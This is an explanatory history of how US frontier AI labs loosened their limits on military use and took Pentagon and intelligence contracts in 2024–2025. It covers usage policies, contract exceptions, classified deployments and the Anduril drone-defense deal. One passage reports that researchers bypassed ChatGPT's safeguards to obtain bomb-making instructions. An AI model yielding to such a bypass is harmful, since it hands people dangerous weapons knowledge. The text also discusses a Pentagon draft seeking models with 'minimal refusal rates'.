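# Frontier AI labs' turn to defense and intelligence work, 2024–2025

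## Before 2024: the labs' limits on military work and how the Pentagon buys AI

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). At the start of January 2024, OpenAI still banned military use of its models. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025. All four were also selling to federal agencies at nominal prices. Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how far a supplier may restrict what the military does with its model.

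Everyone agrees that the labs changed course, but people disagree about why, and in particular about whether the labs were racing China or each other and abandoned caution to keep up. Judging that requires knowing what the labs had ruled out before 2024, which was less than people tend to remember, and how the Pentagon buys software.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into its intelligence work, starting with drone video. Its roughly 1,100 drones recorded a vast amount of footage, and it wanted software to help analysts read the images and better target strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September. According to The Intercept (2018), the company tried to hide its involvement by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, until Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story in March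 2018.

More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff on June 1 that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

Google gave up a project that its executives had played down as a $9 million job but, The Intercept found, expected to grow to $250 million a year. But Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was then pursuing a Pentagon cloud deal worth billions. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over the work on Maven.

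Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". In the same post, Google promised to keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, called the pledge vague. Maven shows how the wording could be disputed. If software marked a truck in drone video, an analyst checked it and a commander then bombed the truck, Google could have argued either that the software "directly" facilitated the injury or that it did not. Google withdrew the pledge in February 2025.

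### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbade at the end of 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic set their limits in usage policies, the published rules on what customers may not do with a lab's models. OpenAI's was blunter. Until January 10, 2024, it banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Read literally, the ban covered administrative work such as army payroll as well as weapons design. The policy also ruled out "high risk government decision-making".

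OpenAI did not make clear whether it meant to enforce its limits on military work against the US government. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps for the military and the spy agencies, spoke at a conference about using tools like ChatGPT to help its analysts. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that when asked how the company would apply its policy to such a customer, an OpenAI spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. By January 2024 The Intercept had also found custom ChatGPT bots which suggested that military personnel were already using the product to speed up paperwork. The bots are weak evidence of a breach and no evidence that OpenAI knew of one. But because OpenAI would not say whether its plainest rule applied to such an obvious customer, the policy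 committed it to little.

Anthropic had no general ban on military use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective that September, forbade customers to design, market, help distribute or use weapons. It also listed "battlefield management applications" among the banned ways of tracking and targeting people, along with facial recognition and predictive policing. It did not mention other military work. On paper, the policy was stricter with law enforcement, banning all uses except a few, such as call centers, accounting and the search for missing persons.

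Before 2024, OpenAI had a blanket ban on military work, while Anthropic and Google ruled out only weapons and some surveillance. How far each company moved afterwards therefore has to be measured against its own earlier policy.

### Policy, contract and refusal

A lab's published policy can stop a military customer from using a model in a particular way, but so can limits in the customer's contract or a refusal by the model. People often confuse these, which causes trouble because they differ in who controls them and who can see them.

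A lab writes its own usage policy and can change it unilaterally at any time. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) told users that "Our policies may change as we learn more about use and abuse". Customers are bound by agreement to follow the rules, and those who accepted Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), for instance, acknowledged that they had read its usage policy. Enforcement mostly depends on the lab finding out about violations. Both companies' enforcement clauses began with "If we discover" and provided for requests for changes and, in serious cases, suspension. The main advantage of a published policy is that anyone can read it. When OpenAI deleted its military ban without announcing it, The Intercept reported the change two days later.

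A lab cannot quietly amend a contract on its own, and the contract's terms can be tighter or looser than the lab's public policy. A usage exception, for example, lets a chosen customer do something that the published policy forbids. Outsiders rarely get to read these contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on 400-odd pages that the government released only after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with much of the text blacked out. Senators do not seem to have much more access. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies while giving "virtually no details" of the contracts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

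This makes the public policy a poor guide to what the Pentagon in particular may do. In 2026 OpenAI's public *Usage Policies* still barred the development, procurement and use of weapons. That year the company was also supplying the military's classified networks under a contract that the public could see only in fragments.

A lab trains its model to refuse certain requests, and the model then refuses them whether or not anyone at the company is watching. When reporters for The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it replied, "I can’t provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Ordinarily only the lab can change this behavior, by retraining the model or supplying a different version, though users can download and retrain some models,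 such as Meta's Llama. Anyone can test what a public model refuses by typing in questions, but only the lab and officials with access can test a version made exclusively for government.

According to the same reporting, the papers the Pentagon released included a contract document describing "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that someone at the Pentagon had recognized that a model can refuse work that the policy and the contract both allow.

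The Department of Defense also has its own rules for autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must prove reliable under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, once before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. The directive does not ban such weapons, and the department can revise it as long as it notifies Congress.

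### How the Pentagon buys AI

A lab can sell its model to the Pentagon directly or through a company that already does business there and includes the model in its own product. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and offer AI models to run on it, while Palantir builds other companies' models into its software. These firms started classified work years before the AI labs. US intelligence agencies, for example, arranged to put classified material on Amazon's cloud as early as 2013.

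When a lab's models are sold through another firm, it is less clear whose rules apply. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, offers OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which relays a Wired report based on unnamed sources, the Pentagon was experimenting with that service in 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year and that Microsoft's terms of service governed it. OpenAI had written that its policies covered "all users" of its models, so its ban seemed to cover the Pentagon's use through Microsoft too, but if the report is right, the ban did not prevent the experiments. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* expressly includes customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized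 resellers.

An intermediary can also keep a lab's name out of the records, as ECS Federal did for Google. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies working in classified settings. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) warned that such partnerships may obscure OpenAI's work, because the other firm appears as the main contractor. A search of federal contracts for "OpenAI" will therefore miss some of that work.

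Secret work needs a further approval. The Pentagon keeps secret information on classified networks, which are government systems with no connection to the public internet, and it grades cloud systems by how sensitive the information they hold may be. Impact Level 6, or IL6, covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret work needs separate approval, which Azure OpenAI did not have until 2025. Getting a model onto a classified network gives a lab access to the military's most sensitive work. It presumably also makes misuse harder to spot, so a policy that starts with "If we discover" is less effective there.

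The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the most important office in the 2025 deals. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes its job as spreading the use of data, analytics and AI through the Defense Department. The CDAO contracted with the labs through prototype agreements (formally "Prototype Other Transaction Agreements"), which The Decoder describes as a flexible approach outside the standard federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon uses them to have a company build and test something new faster than the ordinary process allows.

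When the CDAO (2025) announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, it gave each a "$200M ceiling", which is the most the contract can pay out. The money obligated, meaning what the government has legally committed to spend so far, may be a small fraction of that. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, or individual jobs under the agreement, so a lab could hold an award and still win little work. The combined ceiling of $800 million therefore doesn't show how much the Pentagon spent on frontier AI.

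### What counts as racing

Talk of an AI race began before any of these contracts. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who started Maven, was worried about China's progress in military AI. By 2018 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, was comparing the importance of winning the global race to adopt AI with that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. This race between states, chiefly the US and China, to lead in AI is distinct from the race between labs, in which companies compete to lead in capability, customers or influence.

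The charge against the labs is that they made racing a priority, meaning that they put speed or staying ahead of a rival above caution when the two conflicted. Competing is not reckless in itself. A lab that finishes every test it thinks necessary before selling software to an army has not made that choice, even if one objects to military work.

A company can also take part in either the race between states or the race between labs without taking part in the other. Suppose a company, Larkspur, has a model that plans routes for supply convoys. Its testers want three more months because the model sometimes includes bridges that don't exist. The managers expect a Chinese system to be ready by spring, so they overrule the testers and deliver the model to the US Army now. They also give the design to two American competitors for free so that the Army will have more than one supplier. Larkspur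 has put speed above caution in the race between states but given up its lead in the race between labs.

Real cases are harder to interpret because a company that only wants to win a customer from a domestic competitor also has good reason to talk about China. Better evidence would be a record of which rival managers had in mind when they cut a test short or dropped a limit.

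## January to October 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic loosen their written rules

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their rules to allow more national security work. OpenAI rewrote the public policy that bound all its customers. Anthropic kept its public policy and wrote usage exceptions into its contracts with agencies it had selected. Both companies made these changes before the White House told agencies, in October, to adopt frontier models faster.

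### OpenAI drops the military ban

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI replaced the clause containing its military ban with a rule against using its services to "harm yourself or others". The Intercept compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had deleted "military and warfare". The new rule's examples of harm included developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of computer systems.

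The new version was slightly stricter on weapons, at least on paper, because it banned their use as well as their development, while the old text had banned only development. It also kept the rule against harm, in broader words. But the deleted phrase had ruled out all military work, even army payroll, and the new policy did not.

OpenAI's rewritten policy did not make clear which military uses were allowed between routine work like payroll and the use of weapons. For example, an officer might have a model summarize a week of drone reports, then choose a target from the summary. The model would not have built or fired a weapon, but people might die partly because of what it wrote. When The Intercept asked whether the rule against harm covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say and repeated that nobody, including the military, could use the technology for the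 harms listed in the policy.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, strictly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to a war-fighting system while denying any part in its weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected to the new emphasis on legality. OpenAI now told users that they should have flexibility "so long as you comply with the law" and do no harm, The Independent reported. Khlaaf pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, including some weapons development, so a rule based on legality does little to restrain them.

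Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. The question was fair, though OpenAI had never said whether it would enforce the old ban against the US government either. The bigger problem was probably that breaches became harder for outsiders to spot. Almost any Pentagon contract would have looked like a breach of the old wording, but now a critic has to find out what soldiers are doing with the model, which is often secret.

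OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it "clearer" and "more readable". Felix later added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it was already working with DARPA to encourage new tools for securing open-source software, the freely shared code that much critical infrastructure depends on. It said the word "military" in the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. The newspaper itself reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its Defense Department work could proceed.

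The DARPA explanation is believable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI deleted the whole ban. Fixing holes in open-source software is defensive work that few people would object to, and OpenAI could have permitted it with a one-line exception for cybersecurity. Deleting the ban also made room for other defense customers. By October 2024, according to Fortune, OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work.

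OpenAI also made the deletion easy to miss. The changelog on its policy page says the January 2024 update made the rules "clearer" and added guidance for particular services, but does not mention the military. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, logged the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The entry describes the new universal rules as incorporating the existing restrictions and does not mention the deleted ban. Ordinary users were less likely to notice the deletion than someone comparing the terms on purpose.

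### Anthropic writes exceptions for selected agencies

In June 2024, Anthropic announced that US intelligence agencies could get its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models through a marketplace Amazon runs for them. It was also offering the models on Amazon's cloud for government customers. In the same announcement, it disclosed that it had written exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies".

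The exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent or deter it. Anthropic kept all its other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* also lists domestic surveillance as a barred use, which the announcement did not mention. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fought over this limit, among others.

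Foreign intelligence analysis covers much more than the sympathetic examples Anthropic chose. An analyst who works out where a militia commander sleeps is doing lawful foreign intelligence analysis, and an air force may bomb the house the next night. Anthropic's ban on using weapons would presumably apply at some point between the analysis and the bombing, but the company did not say when. Its exceptions therefore left much the same gray area as OpenAI's new policy, though for far fewer customers.

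On the help page, Anthropic lists what it considers before it grants an exception:

- how suitable its models are for the proposed work
- the agency's legal authorities
- how willing the agency is to keep talking with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

Anthropic itself judges whether an agency passes the test. A spy agency with weak oversight could in principle fail even if everything it proposed were legal. This goes further than anything in OpenAI's January rules.

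Anthropic also restricted the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company grades models by how dangerous their capabilities are and commits to stronger safeguards at higher levels. All its models were at Level 2 in mid-2024, so the restriction had no immediate effect, but agencies would not automatically get the same permissions for a more dangerous model. Anthropic introduced the restriction with the words "At present", so the company had not promised to keep it.

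### Openness and reversibility

Anthropic announced what it was doing and why, but it named no agencies and did not publish the contract language. Outsiders could learn that some government customers might have different terms, but they could not check what those terms were. OpenAI published the full text of its rules, which applied to everyone, but it did not point out what it had removed, and it gave its national security reason only after reporters asked.

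OpenAI's change was easier to reverse, at least formally. The company could have restored the ban by editing a web page, although it would have had to deal with any defense customers it had since signed. Anthropic had put its exceptions into contracts, which it could not rewrite alone, but it could decline to renew a contract or to extend an exception to a newer model.

A mistake would also have spread further under OpenAI's method. OpenAI lifted its ban for every military that could access its products, while an ill-judged exception from Anthropic would have affected one agency. Under Anthropic's method, however, an agency can press for wider exceptions in private, and the public may never learn that it got them.

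OpenAI has since adopted an approach much like Anthropic's. Its current policy, in effect since November 20, 2026, bars national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", and lets the company grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. OpenAI says these approvals may require written terms and cover only the partner and use in question. The change suggests that the general rule against harm was not enough once the company had many government customers, though OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

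### A former NSA director joins OpenAI's board

On June 13, 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, to its board. He had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. He had stepped down earlier that year, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone*.

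In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as the reason for appointing Nakasone to its board. It wanted help protecting its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nakasone's first assignment was the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on "critical safety and security decisions" for all the company's projects.

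Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, objected to the appointment. In a post quoted by Roytburg (2024), he wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," and said there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board.

Nakasone's appointment is poor evidence for either view. He spent years defending American networks, so he could help OpenAI protect its models from foreign spies. His knowledge of how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies work could also help the company sell to them. OpenAI did not mention government sales in its announcement, and it had changed its policy five months before he arrived.

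### The October 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. His October 2023 executive order on AI had required it, as the think tank CSIS notes in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The labs therefore had a year's notice that a government-wide policy was coming.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) justified faster adoption of AI by citing competition between states. If the government did not act with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". Biden also acknowledged that recent advances had come mostly from outside government, so agencies would need private companies to supply much of the technology.

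Most of Biden's instructions were meant to make it easier for agencies to buy AI, though none ordered them to buy a particular model. He gave the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days, the group had to recommend ways to speed up purchases while keeping safety checks, and ways to let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The AI labs fit that description well. Agencies also had to speed up their approval of AI for national security systems, and to plan for frontier models when they built or renovated computing centers.

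The White House's requests to the labs were voluntary. The memorandum asked them to let the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, test models before release. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models for their ability to:

- help with offensive hacking
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
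- automate the creation of other models with such abilities

Other agencies would run classified tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, had to try to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks, then use them to evaluate a frontier model.

The institute would send its findings to the developers, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop a release. The White House left it to each agency, not the institute, to decide whether a model the agency wanted to use was fit for military or intelligence work. Anthropic was already doing something similar to what the memorandum requested. It said in its June announcement that it had given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the British testers had shared their results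 with their American counterparts.

The limits on what agencies could do were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited them from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely for exercising their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits
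- detect a person's emotions from data about them without a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers
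- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The framework classed many other risky uses as "high impact" and allowed them if agencies took precautions. One was tracking people in real time by their biometrics alone, for military or police action. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

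An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these precautions for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the precaution would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies had to publish how many waivers they granted each year, but the framework gave nobody outside the government a right to sue over them.

The government limited weapons uses less strictly than the labs did. The White House allowed AI to help estimate casualties under supervision, and left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which regulates them without banning them. OpenAI and Anthropic still forbade customers to develop or use weapons with their models, so a military customer could comply with every federal rule and still break a lab's policy.

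Biden had little time to carry any of this out. The working group was due in November 2024, but the classified tests, model evaluations and purchasing recommendations were due between February and May 2025, after Donald Trump took office. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old one had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new one gives agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights.

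### OpenAI's statement and the order of events

OpenAI (2024) published its approach to national security on the same day as Biden's memorandum, which it welcomed. The company said democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability would guide the work. Its product policy and national security teams would check each proposed use against these values and the usage policy.

OpenAI described modest work already under way. Besides the DARPA project, it had a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the US Agency for International Development was using ChatGPT to cut paperwork. The company suggested it might next help with logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying and reducing harm to civilians.

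The values are too general to predict what OpenAI would turn down. Backers of almost any defense project can claim it supports democracy and protects people, and the teams that would judge the claim all worked for OpenAI. The statement did not say whether helping to choose targets was acceptable. OpenAI's later *Principles for National Security Partnerships* says that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed" but require closer scrutiny.

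OpenAI's statement was the only step the labs took in 2024 that responded directly to the memorandum, though OpenAI said in it that it had spent "the past several months" developing its review process. OpenAI had dropped its military ban nine months earlier, and Anthropic had announced its exceptions four months earlier. A week before the memorandum, Fortune described OpenAI as actively seeking military work that it had forbidden a year before.

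The government was interested in generative AI before either company changed its rules, but it was wary. The Washington Times reported that the Pentagon identified more than 180 possible uses for the technology in 2023. That October, a DARPA program manager said that researchers he funded had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and made it explain how to build a bomb. In November, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks told reporters that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. OpenAI dropped its ban within three months of these warnings.

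Anthropic's exceptions look more like a response to particular customers. The company said it was adapting its agreements to the "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities of governments", but did not say whether an agency had requested the exceptions or Anthropic had offered them.

In explaining these rule changes, OpenAI cited clarity and the DARPA project, and Anthropic cited the needs of public servants. Neither company mentioned China or any other foreign rival in its explanation. OpenAI brought up international competition in its October statement, nine months after it opened to military customers, writing that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development".

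## November 2024 to February 2025: deals with Palantir and Anduril, and the end of Google's weapons pledge

By the end of October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their rules to accommodate national security customers, but neither had announced a deal with a company that builds military systems. Both did so within the next six weeks. In the same period, Meta exempted the US government and four allies from its ban on military use of its Llama models. Google was the last of the four to change its policy, deleting its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

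### Meta exempts the US military from its ban

On November 4, 2024, Meta said that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta's rules forbade using the models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and for espionage, according to NDTV. Meta kept the ban but exempted the American agencies and contractors, along with their counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the countries with which the US shares the most intelligence. Anthropic had also made exceptions to its rules in June, but it chose agencies one at a time.

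Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change and, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), named fourteen partner companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. Most of his examples were office work. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin, the arms maker, was using it to write code and analyze data. Scale AI, which had Meta among its investors (Fortune, 2024), was adapting Llama for work much closer to combat, including "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

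Clegg set almost no limits on this. He wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully, and he pointed to a political declaration on military AI that the US and many allies had endorsed. He did not rule out weapons, although OpenAI and Anthropic still did.

Meta could not have enforced strict limits anyway, because it publishes Llama's weights and anyone can run the model on machines that Meta can't monitor. Lockheed Martin (2024), for example, had built Llama into a tool that processes data on its own premises. Meta's ban had therefore worked only on people who cared about breaking a license, such as American contractors with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Chinese military laboratories had little reason to comply.

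On Friday, November 1, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an older version of Llama to develop defense applications for China's military. Meta made its announcement the following Monday, so it was reasonable to suspect that the company was trying to repair its image with a patriotic gesture.

Meta had probably planned the move before the Reuters story appeared. On October 30, two days before the story, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government", which Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* treated as a hint of the move. Lockheed's engineers had also finished putting Llama into their tool by the day of the announcement, and Meta could hardly have recruited fourteen partners over the weekend between the story and the announcement.

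Zuckerberg spoke of the public sector in general, so he may not yet have decided on the military exception. Meta may also have known of the Reuters story earlier in the week, since reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish. Still, most likely Meta had planned the government work for some time and the story affected, at most, the date of the announcement and how much Clegg wrote about China.

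Clegg argued that China and other competitors were racing to develop open models of their own, and that the world would probably settle on one open standard, as it had with Linux and Android. He wanted that standard to be American. The argument has some merit, because a company whose model everyone builds on has a lot of influence over how people use the technology. But Llama could become the world's standard without any military customers, so the argument supports giving Llama away more than it supports lifting the ban on military use. The outcome he wanted would also suit Meta's business best. Clegg did not mention that a model Meta gives to everyone is also available to the Chinese military, as Reuters had just reported.

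### Claude reaches classified networks through Palantir and Amazon

On November 7, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software. Palantir said Claude had become available there earlier that month.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst has 6,000 reports on shipping in the Red Sea and wants to know which vessels keep changing their declared destination. She works in Palantir's AI Platform, or AIP, which connects language models to an organization's own data. AIP sends her question and the relevant reports to Claude, which runs on SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting machine learning models. Claude returns a list of ships with supporting passages. She checks the list against the reports and decides what to pass on to her superiors. All of this happens in a Palantir environment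 on Amazon's cloud. The Defense Information Systems Agency has accredited that environment at IL6, so her reports can be classified up to Secret.

In their release, the companies said Claude would help agencies process large amounts of complex data, find patterns and review documents, and would help officials make better-informed decisions when time was short. The Information reported in early 2026 that Palantir's customers had used Anthropic's models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data. To show how much time agencies might save, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours with 78 AI agents built on AIP and Claude. An intelligence officer with only an hour may not have time to check the results, as an insurer can by reviewing a sample of its policies afterwards.

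The only limit the companies stated in the release was a vague one, that Claude would assist officials "while preserving their decision-making authorities". They did not mention Anthropic's ban on weapons uses or its exceptions for intelligence work. Anthropic did not need to change its published rules for most of the tasks they described, because it had never banned military work in general.

Anthropic got onto classified networks early by using other companies' approvals. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with IL6 accreditation, which requires some of the Pentagon's strictest security protocols, and they already had the customers and knew the paperwork. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start as Washington hurried to adopt AI. A lab building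 its own secure environment would have had to hire cleared staff and pass the reviews before serving any classified customers. Anthropic was still relying on Palantir in April 2025, when it joined another of the company's programs, FedStart, to get its own Claude application accredited for government use.

It is less clear that Anthropic was the first lab to reach classified customers. Microsoft and Palantir had announced their GPT-4 partnership for classified work three months before the Claude deal. But OpenAI reached those customers through Microsoft, while Anthropic made its own agreement with the companies running the secure systems. By July 2025 Anthropic was describing Claude as "integrated into mission workflows on classified networks", which is a stronger claim than saying the model was available there. Anthropic probably led in how deeply agencies had built Claude into their work,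 and Palantir's engineers deserve much of the credit.

Neither company mentioned China in the release, which reads like a sales announcement for business software. Sankar promised the government and its allies an "asymmetric AI advantage", which implies an opponent, but Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, Kate Earle Jensen, talked about better analysis and more efficient departments.

### What Anthropic could see

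Anthropic got early access by accepting that it could see little of what its customers did. Analysts' questions stay on the classified network and do not pass through Anthropic's servers, where its staff could look for misuse. Palantir runs the environment on Amazon's machines, and the agency controls the records.

Anthropic knows which models it has supplied and what its contracts permit. It can learn more if Palantir or the agency tells it, or if its employees with security clearances work alongside the customer. The companies did not publish their terms, so how much reporting Anthropic negotiated is unknown.

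In the shipping case, Anthropic would probably not know which vessels the analyst had asked about. It would be even less likely to learn that a navy had later fired on one of them. Palantir might not know about the attack either, if the commander gave the order in another system.

Claude can still refuse requests on a classified network, but it can judge them only by what it is shown. A request to sort shipping reports looks the same whether the ships are about to be inspected or sunk. For uses like that, Anthropic has to ask the customer questions and rely on the customer's honesty.

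Even asking how the military uses a model can cause friction. During the 2026 dispute, defense officials said their dealings with Anthropic had left them worried that it might question how they used its technology at critical moments, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic denied that it would. The friction arises because a supplier that cannot see how its technology is used has to ask, while a military customer does not want to answer questions in the middle of an operation.

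### OpenAI and Anduril work on drone defense

OpenAI moved closer to weapons work than Anthropic had. On December 4, 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve systems that protect American and allied forces from drones.

When radars, cameras and radio receivers detect something in the sky, an operator defending a base against drones has moments to work out whether it is a bird, a friendly aircraft or a drone carrying explosives. Anduril sells software called Lattice that combines reports from these sensors. Anduril (2024) said the partners would train OpenAI's models on its library of data about drone threats and operations, then explore how the models could "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data", reduce operators' workload and give them a clearer picture of what was happening around them.

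An operator might then read one short assessment instead of watching several screens. Anduril said the model would help people judge threats faster, and a spokesperson told Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) that operators would get the information they needed "to make better decisions while staying out of harm's way". Neither company said the model would fire weapons.

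The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and their use of the word "explore" suggests they had no finished product. Defense One suggested the deal might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract under which Anduril would gather and organize battlefield data. The military was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East, so a working model could have reached troops fairly soon.

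OpenAI's policy still banned using its services to develop or use weapons, to injure people or to destroy property. Shooting down a drone destroys property, and the interceptor is a weapon. OpenAI could answer that its model would only assess the threat, that the target had nobody aboard, and that the purpose was to keep soldiers alive. Those are decent moral reasons, and someone who objects to most military work might still accept them. They are less convincing as a reading of the policy, because OpenAI had not written in an exception for defense, and a system that detects, assesses and responds to an attack is still a weapon system even if the model only does the assessing. Lucy Suchman had predicted this kind of reading in January.

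Within hours of the announcement, some OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum. The Washington Post saw their messages, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* quotes them at length. Employees asked how OpenAI could ensure that Anduril would not use the improved systems against aircraft with people aboard, or that the military would not put them to other uses. One employee thought the company was playing down what it meant to do business with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Someone pointed out that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was first built to defend North America against air attack.

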